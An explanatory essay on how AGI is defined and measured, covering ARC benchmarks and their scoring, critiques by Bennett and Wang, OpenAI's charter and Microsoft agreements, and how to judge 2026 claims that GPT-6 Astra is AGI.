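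Chollet designed the puzzles to hold the bottom of his fraction constant. To limit experience, he gave each puzzle its own rule and only a few examples. To equalise priors, he avoided language and cultural symbols and assumed only what psychologists call core knowledge, which people seem to have from birth or soon after: a sense of objects, goals, small numbers and basic geometry. He kept 200 of the 1,000 original puzzles private so that developers could not program the answers.

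The score, however, is the percentage of puzzles solved. Nobody calculates P, E or GD for the systems tested. Chollet admitted that he had not measured how much generalisation the puzzles required, or shown that success on them predicted success at anything else. He also warned that the puzzles might overlap enough for a program to find shortcuts.

The winning program in the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of operations that people had written by hand, which showed how much a score can depend on a program's designers. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, still used grids but combined several rules in each puzzle. People take about five minutes to solve one, compared with 30 seconds for the earlier kind. The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed the 85%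 needed for the grand prize in December 2026, and that the best scored 91.25%.

### Games without instructions

Chollet wrote in 2019 that a better test would let the player ask for examples and would count how much feedback the player needed. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, came closer to this with the 135 small video games described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal, so the player has to explore, work out the rules, infer the goal, and plan how to reach it. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two of them finished.

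The score counts actions. If a typical successful person takes h actions to finish a level and the AI takes a, the AI's score for the level is

(h / a)²

with a limit on the credit for beating the human figure. An AI that takes 20 actions where a person takes 10 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more, because they combine what the player learned in earlier ones. In a game with five levels, the levels have weights of 1 to 5. An AI that matches people on the first three, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and fails the fifth scores

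(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 15 = 47%

This score is closer to Chollet's definition than the share of puzzles solved, because every action also gives the AI experience. It penalises an AI that tries everything until something works. But it doesn't count what happens between actions, so a model can reason for an hour before each move without lowering its score. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy on the older puzzles differed in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand.

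### Training on similar puzzles

A high score means less once a system has practised on thousands of puzzles like those in the test. The foundation describes how this can happen even when the test is secret. A developer asks a model to invent new puzzles and solve them, checks the answers automatically, and trains the model on the successful reasoning. After millions of rounds, the model may have seen something close to every puzzle in the test.

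The foundation believes that this has happened with the first two versions, intentionally or not. As evidence, it quotes the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which correctly translated the numbers in a puzzle into ARC's colours, although its instructions mentioned neither the colours nor the test. This shows that the model's training data included ARC data, but not how much that data improved its score.

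In Chollet's formula, such practice raises P and lowers GD, so the same percentage score represents less intelligence. If practice raised the fast learner's P from 0.2 to 0.6 and lowered its GD from 0.5 to 0.1, with E unchanged, its ratio would fall from 1 to about 0.11, even though its score on the puzzles might well go up.

For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation made the private games deliberately unlike the public ones. It also checked for overlap by testing whether a single program that played two games could be at most half as long as two separate programs. The foundation warns against special preparation by people as well. After studying three of the public games, researchers built a harness, a program that surrounds a model and manages its instructions and memory. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, the model scored 0% with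 or without the harness.

Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a competition system that falls in between. It scored 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3 on the public leaderboards. Nobody trained it on the test games, and it learned each one by testing guesses and saving confirmed rules in files. But Frieder credits the scores to many separate design and training choices, and some of the submissions used a model with extra reinforcement learning. Much of what the system knew about approaching such games therefore came from its developer.

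So a high score shows that a system can work out unfamiliar rules of roughly this kind from little experience during the test. It can't show how much the system or its developers had learned about such puzzles beforehand. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* also objects that the tests may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence.

### Bennett's objection to both

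Bennett (2025), in "What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?", argues that both measures make the same mistake, which is to treat intelligence as a property of software. Let f₁ be a program, f₂ the hardware that turns it into behaviour, and f₃ the environment, including the people who decide whether the behaviour succeeded. The result is

f₃(f₂(f₁))

and anyone can change it without touching f₁. For example, a program may output "40" when the pharmacy needs 40 boxes of saline. If another hospital's ordering system reads the number as pallets, the same program fills the corridors. Bennett calls the belief in a software mind "computational dualism", after Descartes, who thought that the pineal gland connected mind and body. AI researchers, he says, have replaced the gland with a Turing machine.

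The objection is very strong against universal intelligence, because Leike and Hutter proved that the choice of machine can put almost any agent near the top or the bottom. Chollet's formula also measures program lengths on a fixed machine, so it has a similar problem. The ARC tests don't measure program length, but Bennett's point still partly applies to them. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Still, a buyer can deal with most of this by holding f₂ and f₃ fixed. If the hospital runs two programs on the same computers, with the same suppliers and judges, it can fairly say which did better there.

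Bennett starts from Wang's idea of adaptation with limited resources and defines it for a whole system, including its body and surroundings. One system is more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can and more. The definition covers both how quickly a system adapts and how much energy it needs. Bennett defines AGI as an "artificial scientist", a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. It would have to choose which questions matter, plan and carry out useful experiments, learn what causes what, and balance gathering knowledge against using it.

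He also offers a replacement for Occam's razor. A system should choose the "weakest" hypothesis, the one that rules out the least while still meeting the requirements, rather than the simplest. In experiments with binary arithmetic, a small and tidy kind of problem, this choice improved the rate of generalisation by 110% to 500% over choosing the simplest.

Bennett's definition often can't rank two systems. If one can order medicines but not draw up a rota, and another can do only the rota, neither is more adaptable, because neither can complete everything the other can. Legg and Hutter's weights would always produce a ranking, but that ranking would depend on the weights chosen. The human scientist is also a demanding standard, since most people have never designed an experiment, and it is vague until somebody specifies which scientist.

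### Breadth, learning and resources

The measures reward different things:

| Measure | Breadth | Economy of learning | Economy of resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | Rewards it most, over all computable environments | Rewards it indirectly, since slow learners miss rewards | Ignores it |
| Chollet's formula | Rewards it within a chosen set of tasks | Rewards it most | Leaves it out, but could include it |
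| ARC-AGI-3 score | Covers only one kind of game | Counts actions | Ignores it |
| Bennett's adaptability | Requires every task the other system can do, and more | Includes it | Includes energy |

Suppose the hospital tries three systems that start with similar knowledge. The first can learn all twelve of the pharmacy's jobs but needs 500 practice decisions for each. The second can learn only four of the jobs but needs just 20 decisions for each. The third learns the same four from 40 decisions each and uses a hundredth as much computing as the second.

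The first system would probably score highest on universal intelligence if the rewards continued long after practice ended. The second would probably score highest on Chollet's measure, even if the measure covered all twelve jobs. As a rough guide, dividing the number of jobs each system learns by the decisions it needs per job gives 12/500 = 0.024 for the first, 4/20 = 0.2 for the second and 4/40 = 0.1 for the third.

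Bennett's ranking depends on what the hospital includes in the task. With no limits on practice or computing, the first system can do everything the others can and more. If the hospital allows only 50 practice decisions for each job, the first can do none of the jobs and the other two rank equally. If it also has only enough computing for the third system, only that system can do any of the jobs.

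## Finding out which definition a speaker is using

Many people talk about AGI without saying which definition or measure they mean. Suppose a salesperson tells the hospital's managers that her company's AGI "outperforms pharmacists". The managers can find out most of what she means by asking five questions.

1. Compared with whom? She may mean new graduates, pharmacists with five years' experience, or the best pharmacist in the country. If she compares the system with nobody and talks about how it changes with experience, she is probably using a principle definition.
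2. On which tasks? A list of jobs, such as ordering and finding substitutes, suggests a capability definition. A list of mental abilities, such as memory and planning, suggests a function definition.
3. Must it learn new tasks? "It can do these twelve jobs" and "you can train it to do any job" are different claims. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues count this distinction among eight senses of "generality" in machine learning.
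4. At what cost? Joscha Bach, a veteran of the AGI movement, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to devour the whole internet or use vast computing power for the simplest query. Someone who counts only finished work would ignore both costs.
5. One system or several? "AI can play chess, read mammograms and design proteins" may describe three programs, none of which can do the others' work.

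The company's tests are often better evidence of its definition than the salesperson's description. If she says that the system learns like a person, but the brochure gives only the percentage of correct orders on a fixed set of records, the company is using a capability definition in practice. If it instead reported how quickly mistakes fell after a new ward opened, it would be measuring something closer to Wang's principle.

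But people with different definitions sometimes run the same tests, so the managers should also ask her about two imaginary systems. One does all twelve pharmacy jobs on the day it arrives but never learns anything more. The other can't do any of them at first but learns each one within a month. If she calls only the first system AGI, she is using a capability definition. If she calls only the second AGI, she is using a principle definition. If she is using a function definition, she would want to know which abilities each system has, and would reject the first if her definition requires learning during use.

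Like Laird, Wang warns that a claimed ability may rest on a single demonstration, so the managers should also ask how many examples support each claim.

### Four readings of "general"

Even people who agree about intelligence can disagree about the word "general". In the February 2026 version of his online introduction, Wang distinguishes four readings:

| A general system can | Who reads it this way | Main weakness |
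|---|---|---|
| Solve all problems | Some critics of AGI research | No system could do this |
| Solve all problems that people can solve | Many people who see large language models as the way to AGI | It makes human beings the standard and looks only at behaviour |
| Solve all computable problems | Those who count models like AIXI as AGI | It is unrealistic, since no computer can run AIXI |
| Try to solve any problem it can represent | Those who count systems like NARS as AGI | It is vague, and such a system may seem quite unlike a person |

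Three problems show how these readings differ. The first is to find a substitute for an antibiotic, which people can do. The second is to check every combination of 60 medicines. A computer could do this given tens of thousands of years, but no person could, so only the second reading leaves it out. The third is to tell, for every possible computer program, whether it will ever stop running. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this, so only the first reading requires a general system to solve it. Under the fourth reading, NARS could still accept the question about a particular program and guess the answer from its experience with similar programs.

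Wang says no AGI researcher has proposed the first reading as a goal. Hassabis accused LeCun of much the same mistake, confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence.

The second reading is the most intuitive, and Wang traces many of the current arguments about language models to it. It is also ambiguous, because "people" could mean one person or all of them together. If a general system has to do everything that any human being can do, then no human being has general intelligence. The chief pharmacist, for example, can't perform heart surgery or write a symphony. The standard is far lower if the system only has to do what a typical person can do, so two people who both accept the second reading may still disagree about whether a system meets it.

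The third reading has the advantage of being fully formal, but only the fourth does not require success. Wang defends the fourth reading with evidence from cognitive science, presumably because people also take on problems they may not be able to solve. But someone could claim that a program that answered "I don't know" to every question was trying. The reading therefore also needs Wang's condition that an attempt should make the best use of the system's experience and time, which is harder to check than whether an answer is correct.

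### The AGI movement and mainstream AI

Members of the AGI movement usually use "AGI" to mean a research programme as well as a future machine. Wang and Goertzel describe the programme as work on intelligence as a general-purpose capability, including the ability to "broadly generalize to fundamentally new areas". They treat this as one problem, whereas mainstream AI consists of many, such as recognising images, translating text and proving theorems. Researchers can spend a career on one of these without taking a position on intelligence.

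The two groups also tend to publish different things. According to Wang, an AGI project typically has three parts: a theory of intelligence in ordinary language, a model of the theory in symbols or mathematics, and a computer program that implements the model. NARS has all three: Wang's account of adaptation, the logic of frequency and confidence, and the software. A mainstream paper is more likely to present one new method and its score on a benchmark. Such a result is easier to check than a design for a whole mind, but it may not show much about how the method would work with others. Wang adds that mainstream researchers study all the techniques that AGI projects use, but that using one in a general-purpose system leads to very different design decisions.

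Speakers may also differ on whether general AI differs from narrow AI in kind or in degree. Suppose programmers expand a pharmacy program from one job to twelve over two years, adding each job by hand. Someone who sees generality as a matter of degree would say the program had become much more general. Most of the AGI movement would say it was still narrow, since it couldn't take on a thirteenth job by itself. In their opening chapter, Pennachin and Goertzel call for one program that handles many domains and "controls itself autonomously", with its own thoughts, feelings and weaknesses. Adding jobs to a program would never produce that. Many researchers on both sides think that *intelligence* comes in degrees, so a speaker can call one general system more intelligent than another and still hold that narrow systems differ from both in kind.

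People in the AGI movement hold different definitions of AI, so membership does not show which one a speaker is using. Wang classifies AIXI and NARS by principle, Soar by function, and ACT-R by behaviour. He puts Cyc, a project to encode at least a million everyday facts, under capability. His list of representative AGI projects also includes ChatGPT, but leaves out AlphaGo because its makers did not clearly aim it at AGI.

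*Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence of how mainstream researchers use the word "intelligence". It reports a survey of 303 researchers, conducted between November 2024 and January 2025. Most worked in universities, and they included linguists and neuroscientists as well as AI researchers. When asked which criteria mattered to their use of the word, 86% chose generalization, 83% adaptability and 83% reasoning, while 55% chose achieving goals. Only 16.2% said that developing intelligent systems was one of their research goals.

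The 83% for adaptability supports Wang less than it seems to, because Højer and colleagues defined adaptability as "making sense of new environments and/or handling novel tasks". A language model that its makers never update can handle a novel request, so it could meet this definition, but it would not meet Wang's, which requires the system itself to change with experience. Two researchers could therefore agree that intelligence requires adaptability but disagree about whether such a model meets that requirement.

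Companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind now share the AGI movement's goal of building general systems, and they mostly support their claims with benchmark scores, as mainstream AI researchers do.

### OpenAI's charter and its agreements with Microsoft

OpenAI's April 2018 charter defines AGI by capability, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This partly answers the question about tasks, but it doesn't specify whether the humans are average workers or experts, or how to count "most". It sets no limit on cost and does not require learning. Because "systems" is plural, a collection of specialised programs might qualify.

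The phrase "highly autonomous" adds a condition that many capability definitions lack. A system that writes excellent orders whenever a pharmacist asks might outperform her at that task without being able to run the pharmacy. Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, reviewed several definitions of AGI and found that they generally assumed this kind of agency as well as generality.

OpenAI has also used a second definition, describing AGI in *Our vision for the future of AGI* as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". A system that only answered questions could be smarter than any human without being autonomous. Conversely, a system could outperform people at most paid work and still be worse at unpaid work such as bringing up a child. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues similarly object that economic definitions reduce scientific and social questions about what to build to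 a single economic measure.

For several years, a great deal of money depended on what OpenAI meant by AGI. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) follows the wording from 2019, when OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Under their agreement, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. This gave OpenAI a reason to want a low standard for AGI and Microsoft a reason to want a high one.

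The charter's definition was too loose for a contract. In December 2024, The Information reported that a 2023 agreement had used a financial test instead. Under that test, OpenAI would have AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

The $100 billion profit test does not work as an account of intelligence. A narrow program for placing advertisements could earn that much, and a brilliant general system might earn much less if competitors sold similar ones cheaply. The test makes more sense as part of a bargain, since it would have let the investors get their money before Microsoft lost its rights. In Carnap's terms, it gave up nearly all similarity to the ordinary concept for exactness. It was still not completely exact, because somebody would have had to judge what profits the systems were *able* to generate.

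In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. The panel takes the final decision away from OpenAI, which would gain from a declaration, but its members still need a definition to apply. In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI had not changed.

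They replaced these arrangements on 27 April 2026. Microsoft (2026) lists the current terms:

- Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, and the licence is no longer exclusive.
- OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".
- Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own revenue.

The list does not mention AGI. Willison concludes from the words about technology progress that the AGI clause is gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reports this. So under the published terms, neither company stood to gain or lose anything when OpenAI's president said in September that "we're there".

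OpenAI's public emphasis changed at about the same time. The day before the new agreement, the company published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). According to *OpenAI just changed its principals. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026), the new principles focus less on AGI than the charter did and prioritize spreading the technology more widely.

### From breadth to superhuman level

The charter also illustrates a wider change in the meaning of AGI. Wang and Goertzel's 2012 description is about breadth and doesn't compare the system with people, whereas both of OpenAI's definitions require it to be better than people. In *Scientific American* in September 2026, Musser describes how the idea of generality has gradually merged with that of superhuman intelligence.

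The early AGI researchers expected machines to surpass people eventually, but they regarded AGI and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as separate stages. Goertzel told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point", and that he and others expected AGI to lead to ASI. Agüera y Arcas of Google says that many people who now say "AGI" mean what he would call ASI, or mean that the machine is conscious or has a soul.

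Breadth and level are independent, so Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" grades them separately. In 2023 Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that AGI had already arrived, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. That was a claim about breadth. Someone who replied that the models made too many mistakes was talking about level, and they could both be right. Agüera y Arcas goes further and suggests that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that mastering it opens the way to a much broader capacity in a machine. He doesn't claim this of people, who can lose their language through brain damage and still play chess or compose music.

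The table shows how differently various groups use human beings as a standard, and whether they require a system to learn during use.

| Group or project | Kind of definition | Comparison with people | Is learning during use required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NARS | Principle | None | Yes |
| AIXI and universal intelligence | Principle | None | In effect, because the agent starts without knowing its environment |
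| Cognitive architectures such as Soar | Function | People supply the list of abilities | Usually |
| ARC Prize Foundation (ARC-AGI-3) | Principle, scored on games | The number of actions people need | Yes, within each game |
| Google DeepMind's ten faculties | Function | A sample of adults | It is one of the ten |
| OpenAI's charter | Capability | Better than people at most paid work | Not mentioned |
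| OpenAI and Microsoft's 2023 agreement | Profit, which is closest to capability | None | No |
| Mainstream researchers | No shared definition | Varies | Most value adaptability, in a looser sense |

A speaker may switch between definitions without noticing. For example, a company might announce AGI based on scores across a broad set of benchmarks, and its customers might then expect a system that learns their business like a new employee.

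### The Monett and Lewis survey

Wang's supporters can cite one survey in which most respondents agreed with his definition of machine intelligence. For *Getting Clarity by Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Monett and Lewis asked people how far they agreed with a range of published definitions of human and machine intelligence. Of the first 400 respondents, 224 (56%) agreed or strongly agreed with Wang's, more than with any other. Among all 567 respondents, the figure was 58.6%.

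These respondents came from 48 countries at the first count. About three-quarters were researchers, and 58% worked in computer science. But they were not a random sample. Monett and Lewis recruited them through mailing lists and other sources in relevant fields. In *Research survey "Defining (machine) Intelligence"*, Lewis invited people to help "create a unified message" about AI and to forward the invitation to anyone who might be interested. People who thought definitions a waste of time had little reason to answer, and increasing the number of respondents from 400 to 567 doesn't correct for this.

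Respondents rated the definitions rather than choosing one, so they could agree with several. If 56% agreed with Wang's definition and 55% with a rival, at least 11% must have agreed with both, and the overlap could be as large as 55%. Two conflicting definitions can therefore both get majority agreement. Respondents could also easily agree with a sentence about adapting to one's environment without accepting Wang's conclusion that an unbeatable chess program with fixed rules has no intelligence.

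Other answers from the first 400 respondents suggest there was no consensus. More than half (213) offered their own definitions. Respondents were also split over whether people and machines need separate definitions of intelligence, with 47% in favour and 43% preferring a single one. Only 9% thought that a definition of intelligence was self-evident. But 57% rejected the statement that agreement on a definition of AI would never be possible, so many of them probably thought consensus was still to come. The survey is reasonable evidence that Wang's definition appeals to many people who care about the question, but not that they have adopted it as a goal.

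### Does vagueness serve the people who use the term?

Hanna and Bender attribute the confusion to self-interest. They call AGI a "vague signifier" for a technology that will somehow bring endless abundance, and argue that executives use it to attract private and public money while avoiding accountability. In their view, the promise of AGI helped to motivate both Stargate, a huge AI infrastructure investment programme, and a proposal to stop American states from regulating AI for ten years. They also note that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has said he doesn't have a "one-sentence, pithy definition" of AGI.

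Vagueness and self-interest are separate faults, although a vague promise does benefit the person who makes it, since nobody can show that he has broken it. Hanna and Bender's own list includes the $100 billion threshold, which suited the investors because it was *less* vague than the charter. And Wang disagrees with Legg and Hutter about intelligence for reasons that have little to do with raising money. A manager should ask what the speaker gains from a definition, whether it is vague or precise.

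The usual reply to the charge of vagueness is that a concept can be useful before anyone has drawn its exact boundaries. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarises a version of this argument by people who think that current AI has general intelligence. They say that "we recognize paradigm cases without needing exact boundaries". For example, humans clearly have general intelligence and a pocket calculator clearly doesn't. This is a good answer to anyone who calls the term meaningless, but it doesn't help much with language models. A language model is broader than any person in some ways but may forget yesterday's conversation, and people disagree about which of those facts matters.

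Chen points out that when Carnap wrote about probability in 1950, its definitions were at least as chaotic as those of intelligence are now, yet work on probability has produced plenty of useful results. Carnap dealt with the chaos by arguing that people were using one word for two legitimate concepts, the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis and an event's long-run frequency, rather than by waiting for everyone to agree on one meaning. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, in *Unsocial Intelligence*, find that definitions of AGI rest on incompatible values as well as different assumptions, so this term may need to be split too. Until then, the managers should write the salesperson's five answers into the contract and leave out the word "AGI".

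## Judging a claim that AGI has been built

In the first week of September 2026, two well-known executives announced that AGI had arrived, both referring to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The hospital's managers can't test such a claim as it stands. They first have to choose a definition, work out exactly which system the claim is about, check how people tested it, and ask whether its results come from learning or from skill it already had. The verdict may depend on the definition they choose.

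### What Brockman and Huang said

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, spoke first, at a press briefing for GPT-6 Astra's release on 3 September. The AGI Society quotes his plainest statement, "For me personally, I do think we're there." He was more guarded in a remark quoted in Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, where he called it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He left people to decide for themselves whether Astra qualified, and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he then ended the briefing by welcoming them to the AGI era.

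On 6 September, Jensen Huang of Nvidia wrote on X, "From ChatGPT to o1 to Astra in 4 years. AGI has arrived." He also congratulated OpenAI, mentioned the roughly 100,000 Nvidia chips behind the model, and promised 400,000 more. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, and that Huang was replying to the head of the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas. These interests are a good reason to check the claim, but they don't make it false.

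OpenAI's official account launched Astra with benchmark scores and didn't use the term "AGI". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

### Choosing the definition

Neither man named a definition or a test in September, but both had talked about definitions before. Fox Business reports that Huang and Nvidia have defined AGI as a system that scores in the top tier on professional exams across many fields. In March 2026 Huang told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AI had already achieved AGI. Fortune (2026) reports that Fridman had asked whether an AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. TechSpot adds that Huang thought an AI could run such a company, though not Nvidia. So he had announced AGI six months before his post,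 and Astra can mark its arrival only if he changed his definition in between.

Brockman came closer to a definition in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He called AGI "this blurry thing" and said what mattered was whether a system can learn from its user and adapt to the user's needs. He considered it a detail whether the system remembers by changing the model or by writing notes. His test is closer to a definition by principle than to the definition in OpenAI's charter. He also thought the model that crossed most people's threshold for AGI might be Astra, the one before it or the one after.

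If someone says AGI has been built but doesn't define AGI, whoever judges the claim has to choose a definition, preferably before looking at the system's scores. Otherwise they can easily pick the definition that gives the answer they wanted.

### Identifying the system

Within days of these statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about whether the equations for flowing fluids always have well-behaved solutions. The result would be very strong evidence for a claim about Astra if Astra had produced the proposed proof, but a more capable internal model did, and the hospital can't buy that model. OpenAI then used Astra to formalise and verify the proof. The AGI Society treats the result as evidence of what OpenAI is developing, and warns against crediting one system with what several have done.

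Similar names can also lead people to credit one model with another's results. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes with a simulated robot. For Turing's imitation game, however, the AGI Society's comparison lists only "prior GPT evidence", meaning results from older models. A newer model will probably do at least as well, but somebody would have to run the test to confirm it.

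### Checking how people ran the test

The strongest evidence about Astra comes from ARC-AGI-3, the collection of small video games without instructions. ARC Prize published two main scores. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, where it could carry forward only the notes it wrote. It scored 99.9% in a set-up that used features OpenAI designed for its own models, which also kept Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations.

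The two scores also come from different levels of reasoning effort. At the maximum level, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 98.6% in the other. Two levels below that, it scored 54.8% and 99.9%.

The higher score is arguably the better comparison with human players, because people don't lose their train of thought between moves. It is also closer to what a customer could get. The standard set-up is better for comparing models from different companies, because it treats them all alike. ARC Prize also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way.

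In the set-up that kept its reasoning, Astra used fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median person who finished the level, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage in using fewer actions.

Astra cost more than the human players did. Its run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or at least $139 per game, since ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games. The people who tried the games earned less than $18 for each, including a bonus for finishing.

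The AGI Society lists other scores for Astra:

| Test | Score |
|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics) | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (using ordinary computer programs) | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (expert-level questions) | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench | 41.4% |

A careful judge would also save a dated copy of any company's figures. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Emily Forlini of Fortune compared saved versions of OpenAI's launch post and found five changed numbers. Astra's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% during the day and later back to 4.2%.

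Other companies soon caught up on ARC-AGI-3. By 20 November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. It also listed GPT-6 at 99.95%, so these scores probably come from the more helpful kind of set-up. If scores this high proved AGI, at least three companies would have built it.

### Learning or existing skill

ARC-AGI-3 is better evidence of learning than most benchmarks because nobody tells the system the rules. ARC Prize's staff read Astra's notes and found that it had reduced the games to compact rules, written in a shorthand it made up as it played. In a separate trial, Astra could also write programs while playing a maze game with guards. It began with a program for finding its way, then added one for combat and one for predicting the guards' patrols. This is adaptation in the ordinary sense, since Astra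 changed its behaviour in response to what had happened to it.

But each game is short, and the score can't show whether Astra would remember the maze in six months or use the lesson somewhere else. Nor did Astra acquire its general skill at such games by playing them for the test. ARC Prize listed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July, and OpenAI got from there to 99.95% by releasing a different model. (Some of the rise may also come from a change of set-up.)

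The other benchmarks mostly measure existing skill. A system could get 97.6% on FrontierMath and be no better at mathematics afterwards.

ARC Prize concluded that Astra was a major advance but said "we are not claiming that it is AGI". When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it had warned that a perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike work in a pharmacy, where ward staff may ask for something that nobody has defined.

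### A verdict for each kind of definition

| Definition | Evidence about Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Structure: a model of the brain | OpenAI does not present it as one | No |
| Behaviour: passes for a person | Judges took the older GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time | Probably, in short conversations |
| Capability: useful in many domains | Results in mathematics, software, science and office work | Yes, but so were earlier models |
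| Capability: OpenAI's charter | Succeeded on 20.8% of the Remote Labor Index | No, on this evidence |
| Function: all the main abilities of an educated adult | Strong reasoning, but little evidence about lasting memory | Undecided |
| Principle: ARC Prize's definition | Needed fewer actions than people in one kind of game | Shown only for such games |
| Principle: Wang's definition | Adapts during a game, but most of its skill comes from earlier training | Partly |

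Of the definitions that companies use, Astra most clearly fails the charter's. That definition requires a system to be better than people at most paid work, yet Astra equalled or beat professionals on only about a fifth of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, which excludes physical work. OpenAI's own test of economic work might have strengthened the case for Astra, but Tech Trenches notes that OpenAI did not include it in the launch materials.

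ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Astra learned one kind of game as efficiently as a person can, if efficiency is measured by the number of actions. Showing that it can acquire any skill a person can would take a much wider range of tests.

Under Wang's definition, the answer depends on whether the saved notes count as part of the system. If they do, Astra plus its notes changes with experience, and the remaining question is how well it does so over months of unfamiliar work. If they don't, the system is only the model, which stays the same however many games it plays.

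Wang wrote in February 2026 that, without a consensus on what AGI means, any claim that somebody has achieved it is only a personal opinion. Brockman came close to admitting this with the words "for me personally." But once the speaker names a definition and a test, the claim is more than an opinion, because other people can check whether it is true.

### The Marcus and Brundage tasks

Two people who disagree about AI's progress did name a test in advance. On 30 December 2024, Marcus and Brundage published a bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI, will give $2,000 to charity if it can, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, will give $20,000 if it can't. In shortened form, the tasks are:

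1. Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and explain the plot and the characters' motives.
2. Do the same with a new novel, including what the author only implies.
3. Write engaging biographies and obituaries without obvious inventions.
4. Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description.
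7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no human help.
8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays in the same way.
9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries in the same way.
10. Turn mathematicians' written proofs into a form that a computer can check.

They agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. The terms allow some tailoring to each task, using roughly $1 million in computing and ten weeks of one person's work, but ten entirely separate systems would not count. A panel of judges will decide.

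When Astra came out, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of the tasks (quoted in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*). That now looks too strict for three of them. ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence for the fourth, although its games are small and turn-based, a much narrower range than "almost any" video game. The proposed Navier–Stokes proof is a serious candidate for the ninth, if the judges accept mathematics as science. Astra's work on that proof supports the tenth, but Marcus and Brundage later specified success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. The bet therefore has three good candidates, but only two for Astra alone, because another model found the proof.

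The demand for accuracy in the third and fifth tasks is harder to meet than it looks, because even a low error rate per statement can put errors in most long documents. If Astra's published hallucination rate of 4.2% applied separately to each of 20 statements in an obituary, only about 42% (0.958²⁰) of its obituaries would contain no invented statements.

Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the tasks describe superintelligence. Marcus and Brundage's own classification supports this, since they say four tasks suit ordinary adults, two need an expert, and four are at the limit of what the most proficient people can do. A system that did everything in the first two groups would get six out of ten and fail. Almost every human would fail too. A score of six would therefore be weak evidence against AGI, although eight would be strong evidence for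 it.

### Are language models already AGI?

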